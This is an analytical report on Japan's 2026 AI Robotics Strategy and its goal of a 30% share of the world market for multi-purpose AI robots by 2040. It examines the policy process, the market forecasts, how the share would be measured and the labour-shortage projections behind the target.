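# Japan's target of 30% of the global physical AI market by 2040

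## What Japan announced in 2026

Japan aims to win more than 30% of the world market for AI-driven robots by 2040, a share that the government puts at about 20 trillion yen (roughly 124 billion US dollars). The target comes from the Cabinet Secretariat's AI Robotics Strategy (*ＡＩロボティクス戦略*), which ministries approved on 26 March 2026 and revised on 27 May. The government classes the target as "physical AI", a term that covers much more than AI-driven robots.

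### Physical AI and the kinds of robot

Most factory robots have worked by playback. An engineer leads the arm through a movement or programs it point by point, the controller stores the path, and the arm repeats it very precisely as long as each part arrives in the same place. According to Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, someone has to teach every motion in advance, plan the process around the machine and build jigs, the fixtures that hold a workpiece still. A crooked box can stop the work. The ministries see this preparation and the robots' rigidity as the main reason robots have spread so little outside manufacturing.

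Physical AI is AI that uses sensor data from the real world to produce physical action through a machine. A physical AI robot repeatedly estimates what is around it from camera images, sound and the force on its gripper, chooses steps that lead to its goal, and converts the next step into motor commands. Ordinary control and safety systems run at a lower level and have to react in real time. A model learns the robot's movements from records of real machines and from simulation, by imitating demonstrations or by trial and error, so nobody has to program them one by one. Developers increasingly start from a robot foundation model, a large AI model trained on many robots and tasks, and adapt it to a particular job.

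In lecture slides from July 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) summed up the change as a move from making robots memorise actions to making them understand the world. This is still partly an aspiration, and the strategy lists safety, reliability, long tasks and the division of responsibility between the parties running a robot among the unsolved problems.

The government's documents use several names for robots. Industrial robots are factory machines, traditionally playback robots. Service robots work outside manufacturing, for example in warehouses, shops or care homes. The strategy is mainly about multi-purpose robots, which move on two legs, four legs or wheels, control their own movements and can do many tasks, indoors or out. The 30% target is a share of the world market for these robots. "AI robot" is the everyday term for a robot controlled by physical AI, and by July the government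 was also using it for the market target. Self-driving cars and drones also run on physical AI, but the ministries left them out of the strategy because their markets, technology and rules differ too much.

The Cabinet Office slides contain a table of nine current models of humanoids, the best-known multi-purpose robots. None of the models is Japanese; five come from American companies, three from Chinese companies and one from a Norwegian company.

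NEDO is the public agency that funds and commissions industrial research for the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Under a NEDO contract, the AI Robot Association (AIRoA) is building shared robot data and an open robot foundation model. A company called Noetra is responsible for developing a broader Japanese AI model for physical AI.

### From an expert group to the cabinet

METI began the work with an expert group that met from August to October 2025. Sanae Takaichi became prime minister that October with a programme of public and private investment in strategic areas (Jiji Press, *Japan Adopts Economic, Fiscal Policy Guidelines for Strong Growth*, 2026). Her government picked 17 strategic fields, from semiconductors to nuclear fusion, and within them listed 62 products and technologies, with physical AI first.

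On 10 March 2026 the prime minister's growth council, which includes ministers, business leaders, academics and the head of the trade union confederation, discussed the first draft investment roadmaps. Two days later the trade publication Seisanzai Japan reported the goal of 20 trillion yen for AI robots in *Japan targets JPY 20 trillion AI robot market by 2040* (2026), before the ministries had approved the strategy behind it. The 30% world share in the council's minutes, Japan's Cabinet Secretariat's *第３回日本成長戦略会議議事録* (2026), is for marine drones, not physical AI. Share targets are common in this programme: the government also wants about 25% of self-driving vehicle sales and about 35% of the market for submarine cables.

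Officials from more than a dozen ministries and agencies approved the strategy at a half-hour meeting on 26 March. A METI official presented the draft and no one objected, according to the minutes, Japan's Cabinet Secretariat's *【議事要旨】第２回 AI ロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議* (2026). The March version of the strategy, Japan's Cabinet Secretariat's *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026), already contained the 30% target in its present form. The plan for putting robots to work was less finished, and the ministries admitted that they had compiled it in a short time and promised a review that spring.

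The review produced the version of 27 May, which raised the number of industries from 16 to 18 by adding medicine and the food business. It also included a deployment figure of about 10 million AI robots in Japan by 2040. The ministries also decided to link support for buyers to safety requirements, for instance by making certification a condition. The industry minister announced the robot plans on 30 June, and CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) reported them abroad the next day.

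The last step came on 21 July, when a joint meeting of the growth council and the council on economic and fiscal policy settled two texts that contain the robot target: the investment roadmap, a long set of plans for all 62 items, and the Growth Strategy, a shorter document for the whole programme. According to the minutes, Japan's Cabinet Office's *令和８年第11回経済財政諮問会議・第７回日本成長戦略会議 議事要旨* (2026), both texts would go to the government's Growth Strategy Headquarters that day, but only the Growth Strategy would go on to the cabinet. *Japan's Growth Strategy 2026* (Hamamoto, 2026) notes that the cabinet approved it the same day. The target therefore has cabinet approval through the Growth Strategy, but the detailed roadmap went only as far as the Headquarters.

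Takaichi also ordered a multi-year implementation plan, including investment projects and the main budget programmes, for the budget round at the end of 2026. Ministers had to propose measures for the plan and state who would do what, how and by when.

### Who set the target and what force it has

METI drafted the strategy, and one of its officials presented the text. The Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates the ministries for the prime minister, chairs the inter-ministry conference, and the head of METI's manufacturing bureau is vice-chair. In March the chair was Wataru Sakata, an assistant chief cabinet secretary, who thanked the other ministries for working out the needs and obstacles in their own fields. Press reports tend to credit METI alone, which leaves out these ministries' part in the strategy. METI can support robot makers and AI developers, but the strategy also depends on care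 policy, building standards and military procurement, which METI does not run.

None of the documents is a law, and none obliges a company to do anything.

| Document | Who adopted it, in 2026 | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Robotics Strategy | Inter-ministry conference, 26 March; revised 27 May | Common guideline for the ministries, with a yearly progress check |
| Investment roadmap | Growth council, 21 July; then to the Growth Strategy Headquarters | Planned measures and estimated sums, open to revision |
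| Growth Strategy | Cabinet, 21 July | Government policy that repeats the 30% target |
| Implementation plan | Ordered on 21 July for the year-end budget round | Projects and budget programmes over several years |

A cabinet decision commits ministers to a common position but does not release money, because parliament votes on the budget each year. The Growth Strategy (Cabinet Secretariat, *日本成長戦略*, 2026) describes itself as a compass and leaves the necessary budgets, tax measures and bills to further work.

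The best-known figure is the 10.5 trillion yen (about 65 billion dollars) of investment in physical AI that the government expects up to fiscal 2040. It appears in the Cabinet Office's draft roadmap, *戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」の官民投資ロードマップ（案）* (2026), and combines public and private money without giving the split. It is a projection of what might be invested if the policies work. Officials arrived at such figures by asking leading companies about their plans and extrapolating from growth rates where the plans ran out. For the public part, they used what a footnote calls mechanical assumptions about how far the state would be involved at each stage of development, and they intend to revise these during budgeting. The 10.5 trillion yen is under 3% of the more than 370 trillion yen that the government expects across all 62 items in the programme, though data centres for AI appear under another heading.

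Takaichi also changed the budget rules, creating a separate investment category in which ministries can request money without the usual ceiling, generally on the basis of multi-year plans. Robotics funding requests now compete with all the others in that category, and the finance minister has instructions to favour measures that raise growth and attract private investment.

Two members of the councils raised concerns about accountability. Noriko Endo, a professor at Waseda University, warned on 21 July that such a distant goal makes it easy to stop asking about present results and blurs responsibility, since many of the people in the room would have moved on by 2040. The economist Toshihiro Nagahama pointed to the American CHIPS Act, which ties payments and repayments to milestones such as investment and output, and wanted Japan to build comparable discipline quickly. Under the Growth Strategy,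 the government is to hold regular reviews, but it is to judge the 17 fields as a portfolio over the medium and long term, not single projects by their early results. This is reasonable for risky technology, but it means the government could call the programme a success even if Japan missed the robot target.

### Three goals

World market share is the first of the strategy's three goals. The ministries expect the market for multi-purpose robots to reach about 60 trillion yen by 2040 and want Japan to be one of its main suppliers, alongside the United States and China.

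The second goal is to deploy robots in Japan earlier than other countries deploy theirs, since Japan's labour shortage should create demand sooner. The 10 million robots are part of this goal. The ministries say each installation should also yield data and operating experience that improve the next generation of models.

The third goal, which is broader and has no numerical target, is for Japan's economy to keep growing while its population shrinks. The ministries want robots to help maintain services that involve heavy or dangerous work, such as logistics, care, waste disposal and disaster response. They also want factories to become more productive, and the core software and parts to come from Japan so that the country does not depend too heavily on particular foreign states or companies.

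These aims only partly support each other. Imported robots could ease Japan's labour shortage without raising its share of the world market. The Cabinet Secretariat's *第６回日本成長戦略会議議事要旨* (2026) records a related objection raised on 30 June by Miku Hirano, who heads the AI company Cinnamon and sits on the growth council. Hirano said that the programme's indicators for the spread of AI lean towards sellers' figures such as market size, world share and revenue, whereas productivity rises only when people use AI deeply enough to change how they work.

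### Why the government thinks Japan can compete

The ministries begin their case for the target by conceding that Japan lags in building large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Success with these models has depended on vast amounts of text from the web and enormous spending on computing power, mostly by American companies.

The strategy argues that physical AI is shifting the centre of competition towards what it calls the power to integrate and operate. A model that controls a machine needs data from workplaces. Someone also has to combine the model with motors, sensors, control systems and safety functions, get the whole system to run reliably on a real site, and keep improving it after installation.

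Japanese companies hold about 70% of the market for industrial robots, which are used mainly to make cars and semiconductors. They are also strong in parts such as motors, sensors and reducers, the gear units that turn a motor's speed into force. Decades of running these machines have given Japan data and experience in maintenance, quality control and safe design. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and the ministries think other countries cannot easily copy it. At the growth council's March meeting, industry minister Ryosei Akazawa proposed to start collecting data in elderly care, disaster response, manufacturing and the dismantling of nuclear reactors. Japan has pressing needs in all four areas, and he expects it to sell the results to countries with the same problems.

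The government therefore plans to start a cycle in which robots at work produce data, the data improve the models, better models make robots more capable and cheaper, and more customers buy them. At present, makers will not invest in mass production without orders, and customers will not order while robots remain expensive. The government finds that its 2015 and 2019 robot plans produced trials but little lasting use, partly because demand stayed too small and partly because Japan did not develop enough system integrators, the firms that design and install a robot system for a customer's workplace. This time the ministries want to build supply and demand together, with public buyers in disaster response, construction and defence placing early orders.

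The strategy includes several concessions that weaken its argument. Much workplace data is unusable for AI until someone has labelled, synchronised and cleaned it. Companies that own foundation models, cloud services and simulation tools are gaining influence over the whole robot business, which suggests that scale still matters. The industry is also moving from machines whose hardware and software one maker builds as a unit towards standard modules that others can combine, and the ministries admit that Japanese firms have not fully adapted to this change. If the modules are easy enough to combine, skill in integration will be worth less than the government hopes.

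## How the 30% share is measured

Japan's share in 2040 will be the sales that count as Japanese, divided by worldwide sales of multi-purpose robots. The government took its estimate of worldwide sales from a consultancy, and its strategy contains no rule for deciding which sales count as Japanese.

### Which robots count

The Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's definition of a multi-purpose robot includes humanoids and arms on wheeled bases that drive themselves around a warehouse, but not fixed factory arms, even those controlled by a robot foundation model.

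Warehouse robots that find their own way but only carry goods are harder to classify. One slide in METI's *AIロボティクス検討会 参考資料* (2025), prepared for the 2025 expert group, lists these carriers as a type of multi-purpose robot, but the slide on the world market mentions only humanoids, four-legged robots and mobile arms. Companies already sell carriers, so including them would change Japan's share from the first year.

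The expert group's outline of October 2025 had a wider scope that included self-driving cars and drones, which the ministries later left out. METI's *AIロボティクス戦略検討会議 第１回事務局資料* (2026) reproduces the outline.

In its investment roadmap, Japan's Cabinet Office names self-driving cars, autonomous drones and factory automation as markets that Japan should win at the same time, but the 30% and the 20 trillion yen apply only to AI robots. The roadmap also cites Nvidia's view that the market for physical AI in every kind of machine will be worth 50 trillion dollars (about 8,000 trillion yen) in 2050. The robot market used for the target is less than 1% of that size, though it is for 2040, ten years earlier. "30% of the physical AI market" therefore greatly overstates Japan's target.

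### The 60 trillion yen forecast

The strategy gives no source for its forecast that the market will reach 60 trillion yen by 2040. METI's slides attribute it to *Will embodied AI create robotic coworkers?*, a June 2025 article by the consultancy McKinsey. In the base case of the article's several scenarios, the market for what McKinsey calls general-purpose robots reaches about 370 billion dollars by 2040. METI converted this at 150 yen to the dollar, which gives 55.5 trillion yen, and rounded up. The total is about 60 trillion yen at the weaker exchange rate of mid-2026, but would be 44 trillion at 120 yen to the dollar.

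The categories may not match either. McKinsey treats multi-purpose robots as a subcategory of general-purpose robots, but METI uses "multi-purpose" for the whole 370 billion dollars. The target could therefore cover a smaller market than the forecast does.

In the base case, training data, hardware prices and integration all improve at a moderate pace, and companies steadily get used to the machines. McKinsey lists what a reader has to believe for this to happen:

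- Foundation models keep improving and learn from rich data on physical interaction.
- Robots can work twice as long without recharging. (In 2025 the best humanoids typically ran for two to four hours.)
- Robot hands become much cheaper and sturdier.
- Parts suppliers consolidate and agree on standards.
- Managers accept a long wait for returns and reorganise work around the robots.

In its note to the forecast, METI also lists Chinese subsidies for buyers, a development cycle of three to four years, and a fall in unit costs to 40,000 dollars in the West and 30,000 in China (about 6.5 million and 4.8 million yen). At those costs, customers could buy about 11 million robots in a single year if they spent all 370 billion dollars on machines. Customers worldwide installed only about 550,000 industrial robots in 2024, a total derived from International Federation of Robotics (IFR) figures cited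 in *加速する中国のヒューマノイドロボット戦略* (Jin Jianmin, 2026).

McKinsey estimates that about half of the value could come from China and splits the rest between Europe and North America, with no figure for Japan. METI assumes that China will take more than half if present trends continue. If Chinese customers bought only from Chinese companies, Japan would have to win 20 trillion of the 30 trillion yen in sales outside China, or two-thirds.

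McKinsey's *Japan’s $100 billion opportunity in general-purpose robotics* puts the market at less than 1 billion dollars in 2025 and gives a growth rate of around 70% a year. Starting from exactly 1 billion dollars, 15 years of growth at that rate would lead to almost 2.9 trillion dollars, nearly eight times McKinsey's forecast of 370 billion. Growth of 48% a year would be enough to reach the forecast. The 70% rate is right only if the 2025 market was about 130 million dollars (21 billion yen), which is consistent with "less than 1 billion" but means McKinsey is projecting 15 years ahead from a very small base.

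McKinsey (2026) repeated the base-case assumptions in a July newsletter and called fleets of humanoids in the workforce a distant promise. These later publications reuse the 2025 forecast, so they do not independently confirm it.

Other forecasts differ widely, and most look at 2035 and at different products. IDTechEx's *ヒューマノイドロボット 2025-2035年* puts the humanoid market at about 30 billion dollars (4.8 trillion yen) in 2035, with a focus on car making and logistics. The consultancy Roland Berger thinks humanoid manufacturing could be worth 25 times as much that year, or 750 billion dollars (about 120 trillion yen) (*Roland Berger says humanoid robot manufacturing could be $750 billion market*, 2026). Barclays expects 500 billion to 1.4 trillion dollars by 2035, as reported in Wright's *AI gets physical* (2026), but it includes self-driving vehicles, drones and industrial automation. None of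 these forecasts covers the same robots and the same year as the government's target, so they cannot confirm or refute the 60 trillion yen figure. They do show that it could well be several times too high or too low.

### What a 30% share would be worth

The target sets both a market share of more than 30% and sales of 20 trillion yen. The two are consistent only if the forecast of a 60 trillion yen market is roughly right. In a market of that size, a 30% share would be 18 trillion yen, and sales of 20 trillion yen would be a third, which fits "more than 30%".

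| World market in 2040 | Value of a 30% share | Share needed for 20 trillion yen |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion yen (a quarter of the forecast) | 4.5 trillion yen (28 billion dollars) | 133%, which is impossible |
| 60 trillion yen (the forecast) | 18 trillion yen (112 billion dollars) | 33% |
| 120 trillion yen (double the forecast) | 36 trillion yen (223 billion dollars) | 17% |

If the global market is small, Japan could reach a 30% share and still earn less than a quarter of the 20 trillion yen the government hopes for. Japan could also sell 20 trillion yen of robots in a large market and remain far behind the United States and China. The strategy does not specify whether the share or the sales figure matters more if Japan meets only one. A weaker yen would also raise the yen value of foreign sales, even if Japan sold no more robots.

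### Japan's present share

METI's slides divide the world robot market of 2022 in two. Industrial robots were worth 0.8 trillion yen (about 5 billion dollars), and Japanese companies had 65.9% of those sales. Service robots were worth 2.8 trillion yen (about 17 billion dollars), and the Japanese share was 11.7%. Together:

(65.9% × 0.8 + 11.7% × 2.8) ÷ 3.6 ≈ 24%

The 24% share includes products outside the target, so it doesn't show that Japan needs only six more percentage points. Most of the industrial robots in this sum are traditional factory machines, which the target excludes. The service figure includes drones, according to METI's slides of January 2026, but the target leaves them out. Multi-purpose robots were a tiny part of both markets. McKinsey estimates that even in 2025 the world spent less than 0.16 trillion yen on them.

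The same calculation gives Chinese companies about 29% and American companies about 28%. On this measure, Japan was already the third force that the government wants it to become by 2040. The figures help show what experience and customers Japanese robot makers have, but they can't serve as a baseline for a product that hardly sells yet.

Official data on humanoids are no better as a baseline. NEDO's survey of world product markets, *製品市場における日系企業の国際競争ポジション調査* (2026), puts Japanese companies' share of humanoid sales in 2024 at 85.0%. Their sales came to only 1.7 billion yen, which implies a world market of 2 billion yen, or about 12 million dollars. But McKinsey finds no Japanese company among today's top ten humanoid suppliers and reports that AgiBot, a Chinese company, recently built its 10,000th humanoid. NEDO may have defined humanoids narrowly or missed foreign sales. In a market this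 small, a few orders can also move the share by tens of percentage points.

The strategy gives no figure for Japan's present share of the multi-purpose robot market, but sales give an idea of how far it is from its target. Japanese companies sold about 0.86 trillion yen of industrial and service robots in 2022, and the government wants 20 trillion yen from multi-purpose robots alone.

### Why 70% and 29% can both be right

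The government says that Japan has about 70% of the industrial robot market. McKinsey says that Japan's share of world industrial robot production fell from 54% in 2015 to 29% in 2024. The 70% and 29% figures are both for 2024, and they differ mainly because they measure different things.

The 70% comes from the NEDO survey. In its specification for that survey, *2025 年度 日系企業のモノの国際競争ポジションに関する情報収集*, NEDO asked for world market sizes and for shares by company nationality, so a robot that a Japanese company builds in China counts as Japanese. The survey adds up sales in yen, so an expensive robot counts for more than a cheap one. Japanese companies are especially strong in some specialised machines. In 2024 they had 93.2% of sales of robots that handle silicon wafers in chip factories, worth 103.5 billion yen, and 75.0% of sales of arc-welding robots.

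McKinsey does not state whether its figure refers to units or value, or whether it covers output from factories in Japan or from Japanese companies. Production data suggest that it refers to units made in Japan. The Japan Robot Association's *Orders, Production and Shipments of Manipulators and Robots by Applications* reports production of 176,215 units in 2024. The association divides shipments into domestic sales and exports, so it is evidently counting robots made in Japan. Jin cites IFR figures that China installed 295,000 industrial robots that year, about 54% of the world total, which implies around 546,000 installations worldwide. Japanese production was equal to about 32% of that total.

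That is close enough to 29% to suggest that McKinsey counts units made in Japan. The gap could come from robots in stock or from a different definition of an industrial robot. China's 54% is an IFR figure that counts robots by where customers install them, whoever made them, so it isn't comparable with Japan's 54% in 2015.

| Source | Figure | Whose robots | Unit of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEDO, used by the government | Japan: 65.9% (2022), about 70% (2024) | Japanese companies', wherever they build them | Sales value |
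| McKinsey | Japan: 54% (2015), 29% (2024) | Not stated; probably those made in Japan | Not stated; probably units |
| JARA | 176,215 units, 781 billion yen (2024) | Those made in Japan | Units and value |
| IFR, cited by Jin | China: about 54% (2024) | Those that customers in China install | Units |

Factories abroad do not explain the whole decline. NEDO also tracks sales of robots and their parts by company nationality. From 2020 to 2024, world sales grew by 9.0% a year, Japanese companies' sales by 5.0% and Chinese companies' by 17.2%. Japanese companies therefore lost about a seventh of their share in four years, even on the measure most favorable to them. A single year can mislead, though. Production in Japan recovered in 2025, rising 17.5% to 207,004 units and 21% in value.

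The sources differ even more on the size of the market. McKinsey expects industrial robot sales to grow by about 3% a year to roughly 80 billion dollars in 2040. That implies sales of about 51 billion dollars in 2025, or more than 8 trillion yen. METI's figure for 2022 is a tenth of that. Three years of growth cannot explain the gap, so McKinsey must be counting much more, perhaps installation, software and other equipment.

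The 60 trillion yen figure comes from McKinsey, while the government's figures for Japan's share come from NEDO. If McKinsey's forecast for multi-purpose robots is equally broad, dividing a NEDO count of Japanese robot sales by it would understate Japan's share. A fair calculation has to use the same survey for Japanese and world sales.

### What the government has not defined

The investment roadmap has a clearer rule for semiconductors. There the government aims for 40 trillion yen of sales in 2040 from chips produced in Japan. A foreign company's factory in Japan counts towards that goal, and a Japanese company's factory abroad does not. For robots, the government says only that Japan will win a share of the world market. It leaves at least four questions open:

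- **Robots made abroad.** The ministries want to encourage companies that design robots and pay contractors to build them. A contractor could be in Japan or elsewhere.
- **Parts.** Japanese motors and gear units may end up in American or Chinese robots.
- **Software.** A customer may buy the AI model with the robot or pay another company for it.
- **Services.** Installation, maintenance and updates bring in money for years. McKinsey also expects some makers to provide robots as a service, in which case there may be no sale price to count.

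An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A Japanese company designs a two-armed wheeled robot, has it assembled in Vietnam and sells it to a hospital in Japan for 6 million yen. The robot contains Japanese parts worth 1.5 million yen. The hospital also pays an American company 1 million yen for the AI software, a Japanese system integrator 2 million for installation and a Japanese maintenance firm 1 million, bringing its total spending to 10 million yen.

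| Counting rule | Japanese part | Total | Japan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot only, by the seller's nationality | 6 million yen | 6 million yen | 100% |
| Robot only, by place of assembly | 0 | 6 million yen | 0% |
| Robot only, by origin of parts | 1.5 million yen | 6 million yen | 25% |
| Robot and software, by the seller's nationality | 6 million yen | 7 million yen | 86% |
| Robot, software and services, by the seller's nationality | 9 million yen | 10 million yen | 90% |
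| Robot, software and services, by place of assembly or work | 3 million yen | 10 million yen | 30% |

The customer's location matters too. If the company sold this robot to a hospital in Germany and German firms installed and maintained it, the 90% would fall to 60%.

If an American company sold the same machine under its own brand, Japan's share by the seller's nationality would be zero, even though Japanese parts would still make up 25% of the price. Japan could become an important supplier to foreign robot makers and still miss a target that counts only Japanese brands. The government could not fix this by adding parts sales to robot sales, because it would count some parts twice, once when they are sold and again in the price of the robot.

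A count by company nationality also depends on ownership. If a Japanese company bought a large foreign robot maker, Japan's share would rise even though no factory had moved, and a foreign takeover of a Japanese maker would lower it.

The government will most likely measure the share by sales according to company nationality, as NEDO already does, because it relies on that method for the 70% figure. NEDO also repeats its survey regularly, though the survey would need a category for multi-purpose robots that includes four-legged machines and mobile arms. Under this rule, Japan could reach 30% with robots that Japanese companies build abroad from foreign parts and run on American AI models. That would meet the market target but do little for the government's other aim of having the core parts and software come from Japan.

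## The labour shortage behind the target

The labour shortage is the government's main domestic reason for wanting AI robots. Japan's population figures make the need plausible, but estimates of the shortage in 2040 range from almost nothing to about 11 million workers, and forecasters disagree about which jobs will lack people.

### Population and vacancies

Japan had 122,972,528 people on 1 October 2025, according to the census results in Nippon.com's *Japan Census Highlights Accelerating Population Decline* (2026). The population had fallen by 2.5% in five years, compared with 0.7% in the previous five. The number of Japanese citizens fell by almost 4.3 million, and a rise of 1.1 million in foreign residents offset about a quarter of that loss. People aged 65 and over made up a record 29.4% of the population, according to Xinhua's *Japan's population falls 2.5 pct from 2020 to 2025* (2026).

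The number of people aged 15 to 64 matters more for the labour supply. In March 2026 it was 73.29 million, down 265,000 (about 0.4%) from a year before, according to the Statistics Bureau's *人口推計* (2026). In its projections, METI assumes a faster average fall of 1% a year up to 2040, which would reduce this age group by more than 9 million over fourteen years.

The number of people in work reached 69.0 million in October 2026, the most since comparable records began in 1953 (日本時事新聞, *就業者6900万人、1953年以降で最多* (2026)). Unemployment was 2.4%, and there were 119 job openings for every 100 job seekers (Xinhua, *Japan's jobless rate unchanged at 2.4 pct in Oct* (2026)). Women and older people have taken jobs in growing numbers for more than a decade, which has hidden the effect of ageing. Few are left to recruit, because 80.5% of people aged 15 to 64 already had a job in July (Statistics Bureau, *労働力調査（基本集計）*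 (2026)).

The shortage varies widely by occupation. In July 2026, Kumamoto, a prefecture on the southern island of Kyushu, had 3.07 openings per job seeker in care work and 4.94 for architects, civil engineers and surveyors, but 0.26 in general office work (Kumamoto Labour Bureau, *職業別 有効求人・求職・求人倍率*, 2026). Employers in Nagasaki, also on Kyushu, filled only 18% of their care openings in the year to July (Nagasaki Labour Bureau, *職業別新規求人求職状況*, 2026). These figures are local and cover only Hello Work, the public job centres.

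### METI's estimate for 2040

METI published its first estimate of employment in 2040 in May 2025 and settled the revised figures on 5 March 2026 (METI's *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）について* (2026)). The newest presentation is from June 2026, METI's *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について*. The ministry worked in four steps:

1. With the research institute RIETI, it modelled an economy in which domestic investment grows by 4% a year to 200 trillion yen (about 1.2 trillion dollars) in 2040. The model gives the number of workers each industry will need.
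2. It divided those workers among occupations by extending past trends, then lowered the numbers where AI or robots could do part of the work.
3. It estimated the supply of workers from population projections and expected employment rates by age and prefecture, and again used past trends to divide them among occupations.
4. It subtracted one from the other.

METI expects the number of people in work to fall from 67.1 million in 2022 to 63.0 million in 2040. It still foresees no large overall shortage, because AI, robots and better-trained workers should do the work of about 2 million people, but it expects a mismatch between workers and the jobs available.

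| Occupation | Needed in 2040 | Available in 2040 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 10.39 million | 14.76 million | 4.37 million too many |
| Professional and technical | 18.67 million | 16.86 million | 1.81 million short |
| Of these, people who put AI and robots to use | 7.82 million | 4.43 million | 3.39 million short |
| Frontline | 32.83 million | 30.23 million | 2.60 million short |
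| Of these, production workers | 7.31 million | 5.25 million | 2.06 million short |
| Of these, all other frontline workers | 25.52 million | 24.98 million | 0.54 million short |

These numbers only partly match the robot strategy. The strategy focuses mainly on robots that can work outside factories, but almost four-fifths of the frontline shortage is in production jobs, where Japan already uses industrial robots. METI expects a surplus of 260,000 frontline workers in transport and postal companies, which the robot planners often use as an example. It expects shortages of 1.1 million in agriculture, forestry and fishing, and 310,000 in construction. The breakdown has no separate figure for care.

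This is partly because METI has already subtracted the work it expects machines to do. It estimates that employers would need 2.4 million people to carry and move goods if they did not adopt AI and similar technology, 2.0 million at the expected pace of adoption and 1.3 million if progress speeds up. The reduction is proportionally smaller for a group of health service occupations, at 10,000 jobs out of 620,000 at the expected pace and 100,000 at the faster one. METI's table therefore gives the gaps that remain after some automation, and doesn't show how short of workers Japan would be without robots.

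The estimate also assumes that the government's growth policy works. Much of the projected shortage in factories comes from an investment boom that may not happen. The results also depend heavily on the method. METI's first version, *2040年の産業構造・就業構造の推計* (2025), projected a surplus of 2.14 million clerks, about half the surplus in the current estimate, and a shortage of 2.81 million production workers. METI has since looked more closely at what AI and robots can do in each occupation, and has changed the base year and occupational classification.

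METI expects the largest shortage to be among people who put AI and robots to use, such as mechanical engineers and IT specialists. Japan had 2.36 million of them in 2022 and would need more than three times as many. This is a concern for any plan to install millions of robots, because it would rely on these workers.

### Independent projections

The economist Takuya Hoshino made a separate projection for the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, comparing three scenarios, in *AIは誰の仕事を奪うのか* (2026). Without any AI, Japan would be 8.1 million workers short in 2040, measured against 2025. If only software AI spread, it would have a surplus of 2.3 million workers, and if physical AI spread as well, the surplus would be 7.5 million.

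Hoshino used a government database of about 500 jobs to score occupations on how repetitive, physical or personal the work is. These scores determine which jobs AI affects most, but the size of the overall effect is an assumption. Drawing loosely on earlier research, Hoshino assumed that software AI could eventually replace 25% of labour and physical AI 15%, and that by 2040 Japan would be 60% of the way to the software figure and halfway to the physical one. Half of 15% is 7.5%, or 5.2 million of today's 69 million workers, which is the difference between the last two scenarios. The projection is useful for seeing what follows from a given rate of automation, but it is not evidence that robots will reach that rate.

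In its breakdown by occupation, physical AI would turn shortages of farm workers, drivers and people who carry, clean and pack into surpluses by 2050, but care facilities would be 610,000 workers short with or without it. The care result also follows from an assumption, since Hoshino treated physical contact with people as an obstacle to automation. The shortage would shrink if care robots became capable and residents accepted them. Hoshino thinks attitudes could change as services become harder to maintain.

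Nomura Research Institute expects a larger shortage of about 11 million workers in 2040, with essential services and regions outside the big cities worst affected (Matsuoka and Hayakawa's *人的資本経営に求められる労働需給将来推計* (2026)). In the lecture slides of July 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office cites an estimate by Mizuho Research & Technologies that AI, robots and self-driving vehicles could save 17.2% of working hours, equal to about 12 million workers. But time saved in one job or region doesn't necessarily relieve a shortage in another, such as when the savings are in Tokyo offices and the shortage is in Hokkaido nursing homes.

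The totals differ mainly because the forecasters make different assumptions about productivity. METI assumes that output per hour will grow by 2.3% a year after inflation. Hoshino counts only productivity gains from AI, so the 8.1 million shortage is probably an overestimate. Both find that the mix of jobs is a bigger problem than the total, and I trust that finding more than any of the headline figures.

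### Why a shortage can last

A labour shortage exists when employers want to hire more people at the wages they offer than are willing to take the jobs. In a simple market, employers would raise pay until the shortage ended, because more people would apply and some businesses would drop plans that were no longer profitable.

METI argues in *2040年に向けたシナリオ集* (2025) that the number of workers in Japan falls faster than demand for what they produce, because older people go on buying goods and services after they stop working. Nursing homes can't simply raise prices to pay more and attract staff, because the government sets the fees for care under public long-term care insurance. People also can't easily change jobs or move to another region to fill shortages. METI expects greater Tokyo to have a surplus of 1.93 million workers in 2040, mostly clerks, and Tohoku, in the north-east, to have a shortage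 of 530,000.

The objection that many employers lack applicants because they offer bad jobs has considerable merit. Japan's average real wages rose by only about 3% in 30 years, against about 50% in the United States, according to the Cabinet Office slides. Some openings also depend on cheap labour. In October 2025, companies held back on hiring before minimum wages went up, and openings fell by 1.8% in a month (Jiji Press' *Japan's Job Availability Ratio Slides to 1.18 in Oct* (2025)).

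Poor pay and conditions explain much of where Japan lacks workers, but less of why it will lack them overall. The Nagasaki figures allow a rough test of this. Over a year, 2,773 people registered there for care work and employers advertised 9,124 openings. Only 1,642 of the job seekers found work through the job centres, despite there being more than three openings per person. Pay, shifts or distance probably put some of the others off. But even if every job seeker had accepted a job, 70% of the openings would have stayed empty. Better pay could have attracted people from other occupations, but that would have moved part of the shortage elsewhere. Nationally, only 1.7 million people are unemployed, about a fifth of the shortage in Hoshino's scenario without AI.

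### Other ways to fill the gap

Robots are one of several competing remedies for the labour shortage, and some of the others are already working. The sizes below are rough estimates calculated from the figures above and others in the same sources. They overlap, so they can't be added up.

| Remedy | Possible size | Speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | Some of the 1.7 million unemployed, plus moves between jobs | Months to years | Few people are without work |
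| Longer working lives | 0.36 million workers for each percentage point more of over-65s in work | Years | Health and the physical demands of the job |
| Foreign workers | 3.3 million more residents by 2040 at the recent pace, not all of them workers | Years | Competition from richer Asian cities |
| An end to the fall in working hours | The equivalent of about 2 million workers by 2040 | Gradual | Health, and opposition from unions |
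| Moving clerks to frontline jobs | Up to 2.6 million, METI's whole frontline shortage | Years | Retraining, pay and location |
| AI robots | 5.2 million in Hoshino's scenario | Mostly after 2030 | The technology has to work and spread |

Longer working lives have the best record among responses to the shortage. The number of people aged 65 and over in work has risen for 22 years in a row to 9.43 million, or 26% of the age group (FNN's *65歳以上の人口29.6％で過去最高* (2026)). METI argued in 2025 that the participation of women and older people was levelling off. The October 2026 record suggests that this judgement was a little early, though employment in July was no higher than a year before.

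METI thinks the number of foreign workers could multiply, but that Japan will find it harder to fill low-paid jobs as living standards rise in the Asian cities these workers come from. Pay therefore matters here too. The hours figure comes from Hoshino's assumption that average working time keeps falling by 0.2% a year.

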